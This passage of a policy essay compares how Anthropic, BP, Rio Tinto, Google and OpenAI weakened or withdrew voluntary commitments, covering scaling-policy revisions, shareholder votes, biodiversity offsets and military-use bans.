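They also apply only if there is strong evidence about other companies, and Anthropic admits that it often won't have enough information to tell. Under the old policy, doubt about a rival made caution more likely, because Anthropic needed a reason to lower its safeguards, but under the new one it makes going ahead more likely. Williams and Freund similarly say that Anthropic used to start from a high level and might come down, and now starts from a lower level and might go up.

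Anthropic has revised the policy several times since. Version 3.1, in April 2026, clarified that Anthropic is free to pause even when the policy doesn't require it, as any company is. According to Anthropic's list of changes, version 3.2, later that month, gave the Long-Term Benefit Trust the power to request an outside review of a Risk Report and to approve Anthropic's choice of reviewers. This is a modest step towards outside consent, but under version 3.0 the board approved changes to the policy itself and only had to consult the Trust.

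Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect on 8 July, keeps the division between company plans and industry recommendations but words some thresholds differently. In version 3.0, a model reached the threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons if it could significantly help a capable team cause damage far beyond that of Covid-19. Version 3.4 raised the required capability, so that the model had to be able to stand in for world-leading specialists, of whom there might be only hundreds, but lowered the required damage to the level of Covid-19.

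### Whether Anthropic was right to let go

Anthropic's main argument resembles Kanter's account of GSK, but the harm is wider. In the drugmakers' table, a company that holds back alone hurts itself, while Anthropic claims that a developer that did so would hurt everyone. If one developer paused while others pressed on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the responsible ones would lose the ability to do safety research and influence policy. GSK made a smaller version of this argument when it said that its pledge, which was supposed to protect patients, was keeping medicines from them.

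GSK was describing what it thought had happened over nearly three years, whereas Anthropic was making a prediction. Anthropic acknowledged that no developer had yet paused while others raced ahead, but thought this likely enough to prepare for.

Accepting the prediction means believing that a pause by Anthropic would slow AI development very little and that the world is safer with Anthropic among the leaders. The first belief is quite likely to be true if several companies are close together. The second is much harder to judge from outside, and Anthropic has an obvious interest in believing it. A pause could also do more than slow one company down. Williams and Freund think it would have been a credible signal of danger and might have pushed governments to act.

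The other argument for the change was that the old policy gave Anthropic a reason not to admit that a model had reached a threshold. This had become a practical problem by 10 February 2026, two weeks before version 3.0, when Anthropic announced that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the threshold for automating an entry-level researcher's work. It added that ruling this out with confidence was becoming harder and took more subjective judgement than it would like. Version 3.0 then removed that threshold and kept a higher one.

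The dates fit the suspicion that Anthropic changed a limit because it was about to exceed it. They also fit a more sympathetic reading, and Anthropic did still publish a report on the model's sabotage risks, as it had promised to do for any model clearly more capable than Opus 4.5. Either way, a company that has a motive to misjudge its own models could let someone else judge them. The incentive problem shows that the old arrangement was badly designed, but not that Anthropic had to drop the pause.

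Holden Karnofsky, who led the work on version 3.0, defended it in a personal capacity in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026). He expected some people to be upset to lose the sense that Anthropic was "binding ourselves to the mast", as Ulysses did to resist the Sirens. He argued that Anthropic had always been able to revise the policy and had always warned that it might drop key commitments if other developers didn't adopt similar ones, though he conceded that it was easy to get the wrong impression. Judging by Williams and Freund's account of the wording, that warning was much clearer after 2024 than in 2023, when the escape clause covered only extreme emergencies.

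Karnofsky also stressed how much effort the ASL-3 protections had taken, which might reasonably lead a company to doubt that it could meet the much higher standards alone. He called the move away from the implied pause the biggest change in the new version.

Williams and Freund compare three options that Anthropic had. It could have kept the promise and paused, but fallen behind. It could have kept the promise and used the escape clause when the time came, but then it would have been tempted to argue that its models added little risk even if they added a lot. Or it could drop the promise openly and add new measures, which they think was the best option. They also doubt that Anthropic would ever have paused, so they think it gave up less than it seemed to.

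They still have substantial objections. They think dropping the pause commitment makes Anthropic more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks, because doing so would no longer break a famous promise. They expect less outcry if Anthropic acknowledges high risk in a Risk Report and defends the release. Some people have lost trust in Anthropic's commitments and may doubt the new ones. Other companies modelled their policies on Anthropic's and could now weaken theirs without adding anything in return. Anthropic also sets its own goals, judges its own progress and decides what to cut from its reports.

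They also argue that Anthropic could have promised more on its own without sacrificing much or falling far behind a rival. It might have committed to minimum staffing for its safety goals, or to board approval before releasing any model above a certain capability. The collective-action argument explains why Anthropic gave up promises that would have put it at a serious disadvantage, but not why it made so few of these less demanding ones.

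Williams and Freund's remaining objection is that, by Anthropic's own reasoning, it should press harder for regulation. If no company can keep being careful while its rivals are not, then all of them need binding rules. Karnofsky had written that "sufficient regulation isn't looking likely". Williams and Freund accepted that the politics were difficult but thought that Anthropic had done less than its argument required.

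In September 2026, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called for a slowdown in AI development. In November, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, he proposed a law requiring leading developers to assess their models' risks and accept outside testing, with government evaluators inside the companies. The government could block risky training, and developers might have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. He opposed a general pause.

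This answers much of the objection. The proposed waiting period would restore a little of the lost pause and would apply to Anthropic's rivals as well. But a company can call for a law without holding back in the meantime, and Amodei's proposal doesn't bind Anthropic unless legislators adopt it.

### Promises that depend on rivals

Other developers have tied their safeguards to their competitors' behaviour. In April 2025, OpenAI added such a clause to its Preparedness Framework, its equivalent of Anthropic's policy. The clause lets OpenAI adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm that the risk has changed, announce the adjustment publicly, and judge that it won't meaningfully increase the danger of severe harm. It must also keep its safeguards stronger than the other developer's.

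That last condition matters because one developer's use of an escape clause can trigger another's. If several developers may each lower their safeguards to match the least careful one, a single reckless newcomer releases them all from their promises, even if they would all have preferred to keep them. OpenAI's promise to stay above the rival's level limits how far it can lower its safeguards, though a very careless rival would leave it plenty of room.

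A conditional promise can also raise standards. In the drugmakers' table, each company could promise to stop paying speakers if the other did. If both kept their word, each would earn 50 instead of 40, and neither would have risked ending up with 30. Anthropic's promise to match its competitors once they are all careful has this structure. But such a promise has no effect until the others act, and each company needs a reliable way to see what the others are doing. Doctors and journalists could probably tell whether a drugmaker was paying speakers, but an AI developer's protections against theft are much harder to inspect, partly because publishing the details would help thieves.

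GSK's pledge had no such condition. When its rivals went on paying, it could either bear the cost or publicly reverse the pledge. The reversal was at least easy to see and criticise, which might not have been true if GSK had quietly invoked a clause.

### What the pledges changed, and what withdrawing cost

GSK's pledge had very little effect on the industry. By GSK's own account, no other company copied its ban on speaker fees, even though the ban followed the largest fraud settlement in American health care and won praise from a leading medical journal.

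Anthropic's policy spread much further than GSK's ban. According to Williams and Freund, eleven other companies have adopted similar frameworks since 2023, and legislators have built on them. But publishing a framework is much easier than pausing development. A developer can copy the thresholds, tests and reports while leaving itself room to go ahead, as OpenAI did with its clause about rivals. GSK's rivals could not copy only the easy part of its ban, because a company either paid speakers or it didn't.

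When they withdrew their pledges, both companies offered more disclosure about conduct they had previously ruled out. GSK promised to publish what it paid individual doctors each year in the United States, Japan and other large markets where the law allowed, and Anthropic introduced its Risk Reports. But American law already required GSK to report its payments there, and Williams and Freund note that the contents of the Risk Reports broadly match what developers are expected to disclose under new laws in California and the European Union. The Risk Reports do go beyond earlier industry practice by explaining why the company chose to proceed.

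Neither company had agreed to forfeit anything if it withdrew its pledge. GSK's integrity agreement had always permitted speaker fees and had expired by the time GSK resumed them, so the reversal breached no contract with the government. Anthropic's policy allowed the company to change it. Both companies lost some goodwill. GSK lost that of Godlee, who in 2013 had hoped that other drugmakers would follow its example but by 2018 wanted a law instead. Anthropic's loss may matter more, because its new policy relies heavily on its own judgement of its rivals and its models, and the people who care most about those judgements include many who had believed in its pledge to pause.

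## Pledges that investors turned against: BP and Rio Tinto

GSK and Anthropic gave up their pledges because of what their rivals were doing. A company can also face pressure from shareholders, who lose money if a pledge lowers profits. In 2020 the oil company BP promised to produce far less oil and gas by 2030, but by 2025 it had abandoned the promise. The mining company Rio Tinto promised in 2004 to leave nature around its mines better off and gave this up in 2016, though the role of investors is much harder to determine than in BP's case.

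### How BP's target shrank

BP announced in 2020 that it would reach net zero emissions by 2050 or sooner and produce 40% less oil and gas in 2030 than in 2019. Most of the emissions connected with an oil company come from customers burning its products, so BP's promise to cut emissions by at least 35% by 2030 depended largely on producing less.

In February 2023 BP reduced the planned output cut to 25%. Oil companies had been making record profits, and Morningstar reported that BP had not put the change to its investors. In February 2025 BP dropped the cut and planned to increase production to 2.3 to 2.5 million barrels of oil equivalent a day by 2030, according to a shareholder proposal in PRI's *Strategy disclosure for declining oil and gas demand*. PRI, the Principles for Responsible Investment, is an investor network that keeps a database of shareholder votes. Fortune's *BP chair Helge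 Lund bows out as oil giant ditches renewable strategy* (2025) reported that BP also cut its yearly investment in cleaner energy by more than $5 billion.

BP kept its 2030 target for cutting carbon intensity, the emissions per unit of energy it sells, but lowered it from 15–20% to 8–10%, according to an investor's statement in PRI's *Re-elect Helge Lund as Director at BP P.L.C*.

A company can meet an intensity target while its emissions rise, which an output cut doesn't allow. Suppose a company sells 100 units of energy and causes 80 tonnes of emissions, or 0.8 tonnes a unit. If it cuts intensity by 10% but sells 20% more energy, its emissions rise to about 86 tonnes.

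BP softened its output target in 2023 and retracted it in 2025, when it also softened its intensity target. BP has kept its net zero ambition for 2050, which its board described in 2026 as unchanged.

### Why BP went back to oil

BP set its target in the first year of the Covid-19 pandemic, when demand for energy had collapsed. Oil and gas prices soared after Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, so every barrel that BP planned not to produce meant more lost profit. Prices later fell, and BP's net profit dropped by 97% in 2024. Its share price had also declined in the five years since it announced its climate plans.

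Elliott Investment Management, an American hedge fund known for forcing changes at resources companies, reportedly built a stake of around 5% in BP. Analysts saw this as a push for more fossil fuel investment, according to Net Zero Investor's *BP suffers historic shareholder rebellion at 2025 AGM* (2025).

Argus Media's *BP defends pivot in face of investor discontent* (2025) reported that BP's then chief executive, Murray Auchincloss, told shareholders the company had been too optimistic about a fast move away from fossil fuels and had gone "too far too fast". He may well have believed this, but it was also what an unhappy investor would have wanted to hear, and nobody outside the boardroom can tell whether he said it out of conviction, to satisfy investors, or both.

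### No vote on the new strategy

Some companies hold a "say on climate", a shareholder vote on the company's climate plan. Several large investors, including Legal & General, Robeco and the pension fund Nest, asked BP for one in 2025. BP refused. It had announced its new strategy after the deadline for shareholder proposals.

Unhappy shareholders could still vote against the chair, Helge Lund. His support fell from 95.89% in 2024 to 75.72% in April 2025, even though he had already said he would leave. Several investors in PRI's record objected to the strategy itself. Others, such as the British wealth manager Rathbones, objected that BP had rewritten its climate goals for the second time in two years without asking them.

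Auchincloss, who had led the change, won 97.3% of the vote. Most of the dissenters evidently wanted to register a complaint rather than remove the managers. Norges Bank Investment Management, another large shareholder, backed Lund.

Lund replied that BP had consulted 75% of its institutional shareholders and that a majority did not want a climate vote. The UK's corporate governance code expects a company to consult its shareholders when 20% or more of votes go against the board, and to publish an update within six months. BP's update, *Response to Resolution 3 Voting Result at 2025 AGM* (2025), was a few paragraphs long. BP reported that investors' views had helped inform its search for a new chair, but did not mention the climate targets.

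| Annual meeting | What BP had recently done | Support for the chair |
|---|---|---|
| April 2023 | Reduced its planned output cut from 40% to 25% | 90% (Lund) |
| April 2024 | Nothing comparable | 95.89% (Lund) |
| April 2025 | Dropped the output cut | 75.72% (Lund) |
| April 2026 | Tried to end two climate-reporting duties | 81.77% (Albert Manifold) |

### The vote BP lost in 2026

BP could drop its output target without shareholder approval because management had set it. It needed that approval to drop two older commitments to report on climate matters, because shareholders had passed them as special resolutions, which bind a UK company once they receive at least 75% of the votes cast. BP (2026) confirmed in its notice of the 2026 meeting that both were part of its constitution.

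The first resolution, from 2015, requires BP to report on how it manages its operational emissions, how its business would fare in different climate scenarios, its low-carbon research and investment, its executives' incentives and its positions on public policy. The second, from 2019, requires BP to describe how its strategy is consistent with the Paris Agreement, the 2015 treaty on limiting global warming, and to report on its spending, targets and pay. ESG Today's *bp Shareholders Defeat Resolution Aimed at Reducing Climate Disclosures* lists these duties in more detail. Shareholders proposed both resolutions and the board at the time supported them, according to Ethos (2026), a Swiss foundation that advises pension funds on voting.

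In March 2026 BP asked shareholders to revoke both. The board argued that legal reporting rules had largely superseded them. The UK's financial regulator has required listed companies to report on climate risk since 2021, and the Companies Act gained climate-reporting requirements in 2022. The board added that company-specific duties made BP's reports harder to compare with other companies' reports and took up managers' time.

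Rathbones thought this argument insufficient, although investors do want comparable figures and a rule written for one company in 2015 can become redundant. PRI's *Vote on Resolution 23 at BP P.L.C* records that Rathbones valued the 2019 wording because it tied BP's reporting to the Paris Agreement. The Lothian Pension Fund objected to BP's bundling two resolutions into one vote, and feared that it would learn less about how BP was allocating its money. According to Capital Brief, Legal & General also recommended voting against BP's proposals, as did Glass Lewis and ISS, the two main firms that advise investors on how to vote.

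BP had meanwhile annoyed shareholders by keeping a proposal off the ballot. Follow This, a Dutch group that files climate resolutions at oil companies, wanted BP to explain how it would create value for shareholders if demand for oil and gas fell. BP objected that the group had not submitted the proposal as a special resolution and that the proposal did not direct the company to do anything. Follow This replied in *Your vote at the BP AGM will send a strong governance signal* that the Companies Act contains no such requirement and that BP and Shell had accepted similar filings for years. If other companies adopted BP's position, shareholders would have to clear the 75% threshold for special resolutions or give up on a vote.

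BP held the meeting on 23 April 2026. Each of the three contested resolutions needed 75%, and BP's *Annual General Meeting (AGM) 2026 poll results* (2026) gives these figures:

| Resolution | Board's advice | Votes for | Votes against | Share in favour | Votes withheld |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 22: New articles of association, allowing online-only meetings | For | 3,949,988,783 | 4,432,149,445 | 47.12% | 968,360,345 |
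| 23: Revoke the 2015 and 2019 resolutions | For | 3,962,538,955 | 4,385,409,409 | 47.47% | 1,002,549,415 |
| 24: Disclose how BP judges new oil and gas projects | Against | 2,366,757,260 | 6,789,948,561 | 25.85% | 193,709,411 |

On resolution 23, BP fell about 2.3 billion votes short of the 75% it needed. Shareholders withheld another billion votes, which do not count under English law, but BP would have had only 53% even with all of them. The board didn't win even a simple majority, so the need for shareholder approval was enough to stop it, and the 75% threshold made no difference.

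### What the shareholders were objecting to

Resolution 22, which had nothing to do with climate reporting, failed by almost the same margin, so the result was probably not just a vote for climate action. *BP's AGM votes*, by the proxy-voting agency Manifest, attributes the result to opaque governance as well as protest. Many investors probably saw the online-only meetings, the excluded proposal and the changes to reporting duties as one attempt by management to answer fewer questions.

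Some of these investors may well have liked the return to oil. Manifold, who had replaced Lund as chair, spoke of "overwhelming support for the direction of travel" after the vote. But even an investor who wants BP to drill more has reason to ask whether the drilling pays, which was the point of resolution 24. The Australasian Centre for Corporate Responsibility (ACCR), a shareholder advocacy group, and several British pension funds filed the resolution together. It failed, but according to ACCR, no resolution that BP's management opposed had ever won more support.

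BP dismissed Manifold the following month. The Irish Times' *BP investors push for change at ‘mismanaged kingdom’* (2026) reported that the company gave little detail about why, and that leading investors worried that the cost-cutting he had driven would lose momentum. There is no good evidence that the April vote led to his dismissal. In September, BP chose Ian Tyler, who was already on the board, to succeed him.

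The governance code required another round of consultation, and BP published its response on 22 October, a day before the deadline. ACCR complained in *BP results leave shareholders waiting for evidence of upstream spending discipline* that BP had acknowledged investors' concerns without supplying the evidence they had asked for. BP plans to present its strategy to investors on 15 December 2026.

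### What a special resolution can protect

BP's two decisions allow a rare comparison within one company. In February 2025, management dropped an output target it had set itself, and shareholders could only complain afterwards. In April 2026, shareholders blocked management's attempt to end reporting duties that it could not drop without outside consent.

The shareholders saved BP's reporting, but the company had already dropped its targets. BP must still explain how its strategy fits the Paris goals, and its own board decides whether it does. In the 2025 annual report, the board judged that a strategy of growing oil and gas output was consistent with those goals because the board had considered Paris-consistent scenarios, the strategy would hold up in a range of futures, and it contributed to net zero.

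Follow This (2026), in a letter with twelve investors, treated the 2019 resolution as more than a duty to describe a strategy. It blamed the 2025 dissent on BP's neglect of what a large majority had voted for in 2019. That may be a fair reading of what those shareholders hoped for, but such a duty doesn't stop the board from changing the strategy.

Reporting is still useful because it makes a quiet retreat easier to notice, but it can't do much about a retraction that management announces, as BP's did.

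Outsiders also find it difficult to create such a lock. The 2015 and 2019 resolutions had the board's support. ACCR's proposal didn't, and even a record vote left it almost 50 percentage points short of passing. A board can therefore usually choose which promises shareholders guard, and it has good reason to choose those that cost little. Describing a strategy takes BP some staff time, while a binding limit on output could have cost it billions when prices rose.

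BP could have asked shareholders in 2020 to pass its output target as a special resolution. Management would then have needed 75% of the vote to drop it in 2025. If every shareholder had voted on the new strategy as they voted on Lund, the chair, it would have narrowly passed with 75.72%. This is only a rough estimate, because some opponents of the strategy may have supported Lund since he was leaving anyway, and some who voted against him may have cared only about procedure. Still, BP would have had to campaign for the change and perhaps offer something in return.

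### The case for letting BP change its mind

Any target for 2030 depends on a forecast. Producing 40% less oil makes commercial sense if demand falls quickly. If demand holds up, other producers can replace BP's lost output, and BP's shareholders lose money while emissions fall by much less than BP's cut. A board that comes to believe its forecast was wrong arguably has a duty to act on that. Shareholders can remove directors who get it wrong, but BP's shareholders never came close to doing so. In 2023, after BP first scaled back its planned cut, only 16.75% supported a proposal to align its targets for customers' emissions with the Paris Agreement.

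The excluded Follow This proposal cited a US government forecast that oil would fall to $51 a barrel in 2026, while BP assumed $70 or more. War in Iran then brought BP windfall profits, and the company reported operating cash flow of $14.8 billion for the third quarter of 2026. Neither side had predicted this, which is a good argument against both fixing output years ahead and treating one profitable year as proof that the return to oil was wise.

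Changing course also has drawbacks. Diandra Soobiah of Nest complained that BP had "changed its strategy three times in three years". Nest invests for people who may not retire for decades, so it cares whether a plan lasts, whereas Elliott may not hold its shares for that long.

The claim that owners are entitled to change course is strongest when the owners themselves have decided to. BP's board relied on private conversations with large institutions, most of which apparently didn't want a vote. Not wanting a vote is weaker support than approving the strategy, and the conversations left out smaller shareholders. BP would probably have won a majority in an open vote, which makes its refusal to hold one rather hard to defend.

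### Rio Tinto's promise to nature

Rio Tinto never faced a vote like BP's over its 2004 promise of a "net positive impact" on biodiversity. De Silva, Regan and colleagues (2019) explain in *The evolution of corporate no net loss and net positive impact biodiversity* that a company making this type of pledge promises that its good effects on nature will outweigh its damage. A weaker version, "no net loss", requires only that the two balance.

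A mine always destroys some habitat, so the company first avoids the most valuable areas, then reduces the damage elsewhere and restores land once it has finished with it. Finally, it offsets the remaining loss by improving or protecting nature in other places.

Most of the doubt concerns the last step, offsetting. Suppose a mine would clear 1,000 hectares of forest. The company spares 200 by moving a road and later replants 300, leaving a loss of 500. It then pays to protect 5,000 hectares of similar forest, estimates that farmers would otherwise have cleared 12% of it, or 600 hectares, and claims a net gain of 100. But if farmers would have cleared only 6%, the offset saved 300 hectares and the mine caused a net loss of 200. Nobody can observe what would have happened without the protection, so the company's claim depends on an estimate. The damage is also immediate, while replanted forest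 takes decades to grow.

Rio Tinto did more than most companies to let outsiders check its pledge. After two years of negotiation, it signed an agreement with the International Union for Conservation of Nature (IUCN), a body of governments and conservation groups, to develop a way of verifying the pledge. Twelve technical experts assembled by IUCN produced a review protocol, which Rio Tinto and IUCN tested at mines in Australia, Mongolia and Madagascar, according to PANORAMA's *New protocol to help industry generate a positive impact on biodiversity*. Net positive impact was still part of the partnership at the time of Turner's (2014) *External review of the IUCN‐Rio Tinto relationship, 2013*.

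Few other mining companies could have shown much evidence of their results on biodiversity. ICMM and IUCN (2014) scored the biodiversity management of twenty members of the International Council on Mining and Metals, the industry's association, against ten criteria. They graded management systems because there were no broadly agreed measures of results on the ground, and they relied on information from the companies. The chemical industry's Responsible Care programme had the same weakness.

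### How Rio Tinto gave it up

The year after it replaced the pledge with a vaguer goal, Rio Tinto (2017) issued a new internal biodiversity standard with minimum requirements that "if not met, could materially impact the Group". This wording is about risk to the company rather than the condition of nature around a mine, which was the subject of the 2004 pledge. Rio Tinto ruled out audits against the standard before January 2019.

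Rio Tinto's reasons are less clear than BP's. The change came after a slump in metal prices, when miners were cutting costs, so expense is a plausible motive. The company also had a new chief executive, Jean-Sébastien Jacques, who wrote in his letter introducing its *2016 Sustainable development report* that its contribution to sustainable development helped it to secure new deposits and turn them into mines. If the main benefit of the pledge was access to land, it was worth its cost only while governments and local people cared whether the company promised a net gain or something looser.

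A more sympathetic explanation is that Rio Tinto had learned how hard it was to prove it was keeping the pledge, and a company might reasonably prefer a promise it can show it is keeping. But the experts had been developing a method to provide that proof, and the timing fits this explanation no better than it fits another a critic could suspect, that Rio Tinto disliked the results emerging from the trials.

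IUCN's role also shows the limits of outside verification. Its experts could help to judge whether Rio Tinto was keeping the pledge, but the company could drop it without their agreement. BP's shareholders, by contrast, could refuse to release the company from its reporting duties, but they had no say over the quality of the strategy it reported on.

Another large miner, Anglo American, still publishes a commitment to net positive impact, so competition did not force every company to abandon the idea. Publishing the commitment isn't evidence of achieving it. A study of the world's 100 largest companies, summarised by Altiorem, found that more of them were addressing biodiversity than in 2016, but they had made limited progress towards measurable commitments with deadlines.

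Rio Tinto has since partly restored its pledge. It now aims for no net loss at the operations it manages by the end of their closure. This is weaker than the 2004 pledge because it doesn't promise a net gain and excludes mines that Rio Tinto partly owns but doesn't run, though it is more specific in having a rough deadline. The industry association has adopted a similar approach for its members, which should make the aim easier to keep than a pledge Rio Tinto made alone. But a mine can operate for decades before it closes, and most of the managers who set the aim will have left before anyone can tell whether the company met it.

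## Pledges that government customers opposed: Google, OpenAI and Anthropic

A government that dislikes a company's pledge can take its business elsewhere, and it can also use its power to make the rules the company operates under. In early 2026 the US Defense Department demanded that AI companies let it use their models for any lawful purpose. Google and OpenAI, which had already deleted bans that might have conflicted with that demand, signed deals for classified work. Anthropic kept two limits, and the department excluded its models as a risk to national security.

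### Project Maven and Google's list

Google made its weapons pledge under pressure from its own staff. A petition against Project Maven, whose software picked out objects in drone footage, gathered more than 4,600 signatures, and at least 13 employees resigned, according to TechSpot. Kelleher reported dozens of resignations. By early June 2018 Google had said it wouldn't renew the contract, and on 7 June it published its principles.

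Google never promised to avoid working with the military. Pichai wrote that it would keep working with the armed forces in areas such as cybersecurity, training, and search and rescue, as AFP's *Google won't use artificial intelligence for weapons* (2018) reported. He ruled out only four uses, under the heading "AI applications we will not pursue".

The list led Google to drop its bid for a $10 billion contract the same year, according to Alex Turner's *Why I Left Google DeepMind* (2026). Turner was a research scientist at Google DeepMind, the company's main AI lab, until resigning in 2026.

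On 4 February 2025 Google published new principles without the list.

| What Google would not pursue in 2018 | What the words ruled out | From February 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Technologies "likely to cause overall harm" | Projects that Google itself expected to do more harm than good | No list, but Google says it still weighs benefits against risks |
| Weapons and other technologies mainly meant to injure people or "directly facilitate" it | Weapons and probably targeting software, but not general tools that an army also uses | No mention of weapons |
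| Surveillance "violating internationally accepted norms" | Spying tools that break those norms, even where local law allows them | No mention of surveillance |
| Technologies "whose purpose contravenes" international law and human rights | Systems built for an abusive end, but not ordinary ones that a customer abuses | Due diligence to "align with" such principles |

Only the first item let Google weigh benefits against harm. The other three were unconditional, so no benefit could have justified building a weapon under them.

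The refusals were still narrower than they sound. It isn't clear that the weapons ban would have covered Maven, because the software identified objects while people decided what to do about them. A lawyer could argue either way about whether it directly facilitated injury. Google also didn't specify which international norms its surveillance ban referred to.

Google also promised in 2018 to consider how customers were likely to use a technology, and whether it was supplying a general-purpose tool or building something to order. Google can keep this promise only if it has a fair idea of what the customer is doing.

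The new due diligence clause, as quoted by the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, also mentions "user goals". A military customer's goals may be what the old list required Google to refuse.

### Google's reasons and its critics

Demis Hassabis, then the head of Google DeepMind, announced the change with James Manyika, a senior vice president. They believed that democracies should lead in AI, and wrote that companies and governments with democratic values should work together on AI that, among other things, "supports national security", according to AFP's *Google axes its promise not to use AI for weapons or surveillance* (2025).

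The following week Hassabis gave a fuller explanation, as Axios reported in *Google's Hassabis explains shift on military use of AI* (2025). He said capable AI models were now widely available, whereas only a handful of companies had them a few years earlier. He also said "Western democratic values are under threat" and that Google had a duty to help where it was especially capable, such as in defending against cyberattacks and biological attacks. He still opposed lethal autonomous weapons, which choose and attack targets without a human decision.

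These examples don't explain why Google needed to remove the list. The 2018 principles allowed cybersecurity work with the military, and the list would not have stopped Google from helping to defend people against a biological attack.

The wide availability of AI is a better argument. If an army can download a capable model for free, Google protects nobody by refusing to sell it one. But this argument doesn't apply to specialised systems that few companies can build, and a weapons ban matters most for those.

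The NYU center accepted that Google wanted to stay competitive, but asked it to justify the change and say which safeguards it would adopt. *Google Rolls Back Responsible AI Principles* (2025), by the American privacy group EPIC, pointed out that President Trump had just revoked his predecessor's order on AI safety. The timing suggests that Google felt freer under the new administration, though it may have wanted defence work whoever was president.

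In April 2025 Hassabis told Time that "Nothing's changed about our principles". He said that the fundamental rule had always been that benefits must substantially outweigh the risk of harm, and that respect for international law and human rights was "all still in there". His claim that nothing had changed is accurate for one item on the old list and wrong for the other three. Turner argues that a principle is a commitment a company makes in advance so that it can't talk itself out of it later, and that nobody can violate a promise to decide case by case. Hassabis made the remark a year before Google's 2026 deal with the Pentagon, although Turner's essay discusses it after describing that deal.

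### The condition on DeepMind's sale

Google had apparently accepted a much stricter condition before it had any AI principles. It bought DeepMind, a London start-up that Hassabis had co-founded, for $600 million in January 2014, according to *DeepMind and Google*. Perrigo (2025) reports in *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis on AGI and AI in the Military* that Hassabis got Google to pledge never to use DeepMind's AI for military or weapons purposes.

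In his Time interview with Hassabis, Perrigo said that Hassabis had signed a contract with this condition, and asked whether he had compromised. Hassabis said he didn't think so and talked about a more dangerous world, but he didn't dispute the condition. The exchange is fairly good evidence that the condition existed, but not of its exact terms. Turner repeats the claim, but neither writer quotes the contract.

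If the condition existed, it was an early form of outside consent, because Google had promised it to people who didn't yet work there. But the founders then became Google managers. By 2025 Hassabis was the person best placed to object, and he co-wrote the post that announced the end of the weapons ban. Turner adds that Hassabis had once tried to make DeepMind semi-independent, with its own board, and that Pichai refused.

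In 2018, Hassabis and DeepMind's other co-founders also personally signed a public pledge not to take part in or support the development, trade or use of lethal autonomous weapons. DeepMind signed as an organisation, and Jeff Dean, who later became Google's chief scientist, signed too.

### OpenAI's deleted words

OpenAI's ban was broader than Google's, and the company removed it a year earlier. In January 2024 it deleted the ban on "military and warfare" from its usage policy but kept its rule against causing harm or developing weapons.

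Outsiders could have checked OpenAI's old rule, which excluded a whole line of work, by finding out whether the company had a contract with an army. The new rule excludes an act, so to check it they would have to know what the army did with the software. Lucy Suchman, an emerita professor at Lancaster University who studies AI and warfare, told The Intercept that the change could let OpenAI support military operations as long as it didn't develop weapons in a narrow sense. She thought it disingenuous to separate a weapon from the command systems around it.

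OpenAI's spokesperson, Niko Felix, first said that the company had rewritten the policy to make it clearer and more readable, but declined to say whether the ban on harm covered all military use. Felix later wrote in an email that OpenAI wanted to pursue some national security projects, such as cybersecurity tools with DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, and that the update was meant to give it "the ability to have these discussions".

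The later explanation is much more convincing, because deleting "military and warfare" made the policy less clear. According to Verdict, OpenAI also wrote that it couldn't predict every beneficial or abusive use of its technology, which is a reason to have general rules but not to remove a specific one.

OpenAI may not have been enforcing the ban. The Intercept reported that the company declined to say in 2023 whether it would, and found signs that US military personnel were already using ChatGPT to speed up paperwork. If OpenAI was not enforcing the ban, deleting it partly brought the policy into line with practice, but also removed a rule that critics could have quoted when larger contracts came.

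In 2025 the Pentagon signed agreements with leading AI companies, including OpenAI, for up to $200 million each (Reuters, *Google signs classified AI deal with Pentagon, The Information reports*, 2026). OpenAI reached an agreement for classified work in February 2026, on the day a Pentagon ultimatum to Anthropic expired.

### Anthropic's refusal

Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) summarises the appeals court's account of how the dispute began. Anthropic had loosened its terms for national security customers, but its contracts still prohibited using Claude for "lethal autonomous warfare" or "mass surveillance of Americans."

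These limits were much narrower than the bans Anthropic's rivals had dropped, and they allowed Claude to help with weapons that people control and with surveillance of foreigners. Turner, who had supported similar limits while campaigning inside Google, later regretted asking to protect only Americans.

In January 2026 Pete Hegseth, the head of the department, directed it to put "any lawful use" wording into its AI contracts. He met Dario Amodei on 24 February and gave Anthropic until 27 February to accept. Anthropic's new safety policy, which dropped its commitment to pause, took effect on the day of the meeting.

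Amodei refused on 26 February, saying he couldn't agree in good conscience, but offered to help the Pentagon move smoothly to another provider. Fortune's *Dario Amodei says he cannot in good conscience bow to Pentagon's demands* (2026) reports that Emil Michael, a senior Pentagon official, accused Amodei of having a "God-complex" and wanting to control the US military personally. Thom Tillis, a Republican senator, said the Pentagon was handling the matter unprofessionally and that Anthropic was trying to "help us from ourselves".

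The Pentagon went further than cancelling the contract. On 3 March Hegseth determined that using Claude in the department's systems was a significant supply-chain risk, and on 6 March the department ordered staff to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days. Turner writes that Hegseth had at first claimed military contractors must stop using Claude even in their non-military work. Hegseth backed down, but Turner thinks the claim had already made businesses unsure whether it was safe to buy from Anthropic.

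OpenAI said its own agreement protected the same limits Anthropic had asked for. Some analysts found wide loopholes in the wording, according to Turner.

### Google signs

Google amended its Pentagon contract on 27 April 2026 to make its Gemini models available on classified networks. These networks handle work such as mission planning and weapons targeting, according to Reuters. Tom's Hardware's *Google signs classified Pentagon AI deal* reports that the Pentagon may use the models for "any lawful government purpose". Android Authority's *Google is back in the defense business* (2026) says that Google reportedly has no veto over how the Pentagon uses them.

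Google defended the terms as a responsible, industry-standard way to support national security. A spokesperson said the company remained committed to the consensus that "AI should not be used" for mass surveillance or autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight, according to Engadget's *Google and the Pentagon sign classified deal* and *Google's Gemini AI Cleared for Classified Pentagon Operations*.

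In 2018 Google said what it "will not" do, but in 2026 it said what people "should not" do, and only when there is too little oversight. Turner says the similar wording in the contract isn't binding.

Google still turns down some work. In February 2026 it withdrew from a $100 million Pentagon contest to build voice-controlled swarms of autonomous drones, after an internal ethics review. Turner credits Google for this but points out that reviewers can only weigh a project's benefits and risks if they know what it is for. They have no specific use to assess when the customer may use a general model for anything lawful, on a network that Google presumably can't see into.

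### What Turner tried, and what others confirm

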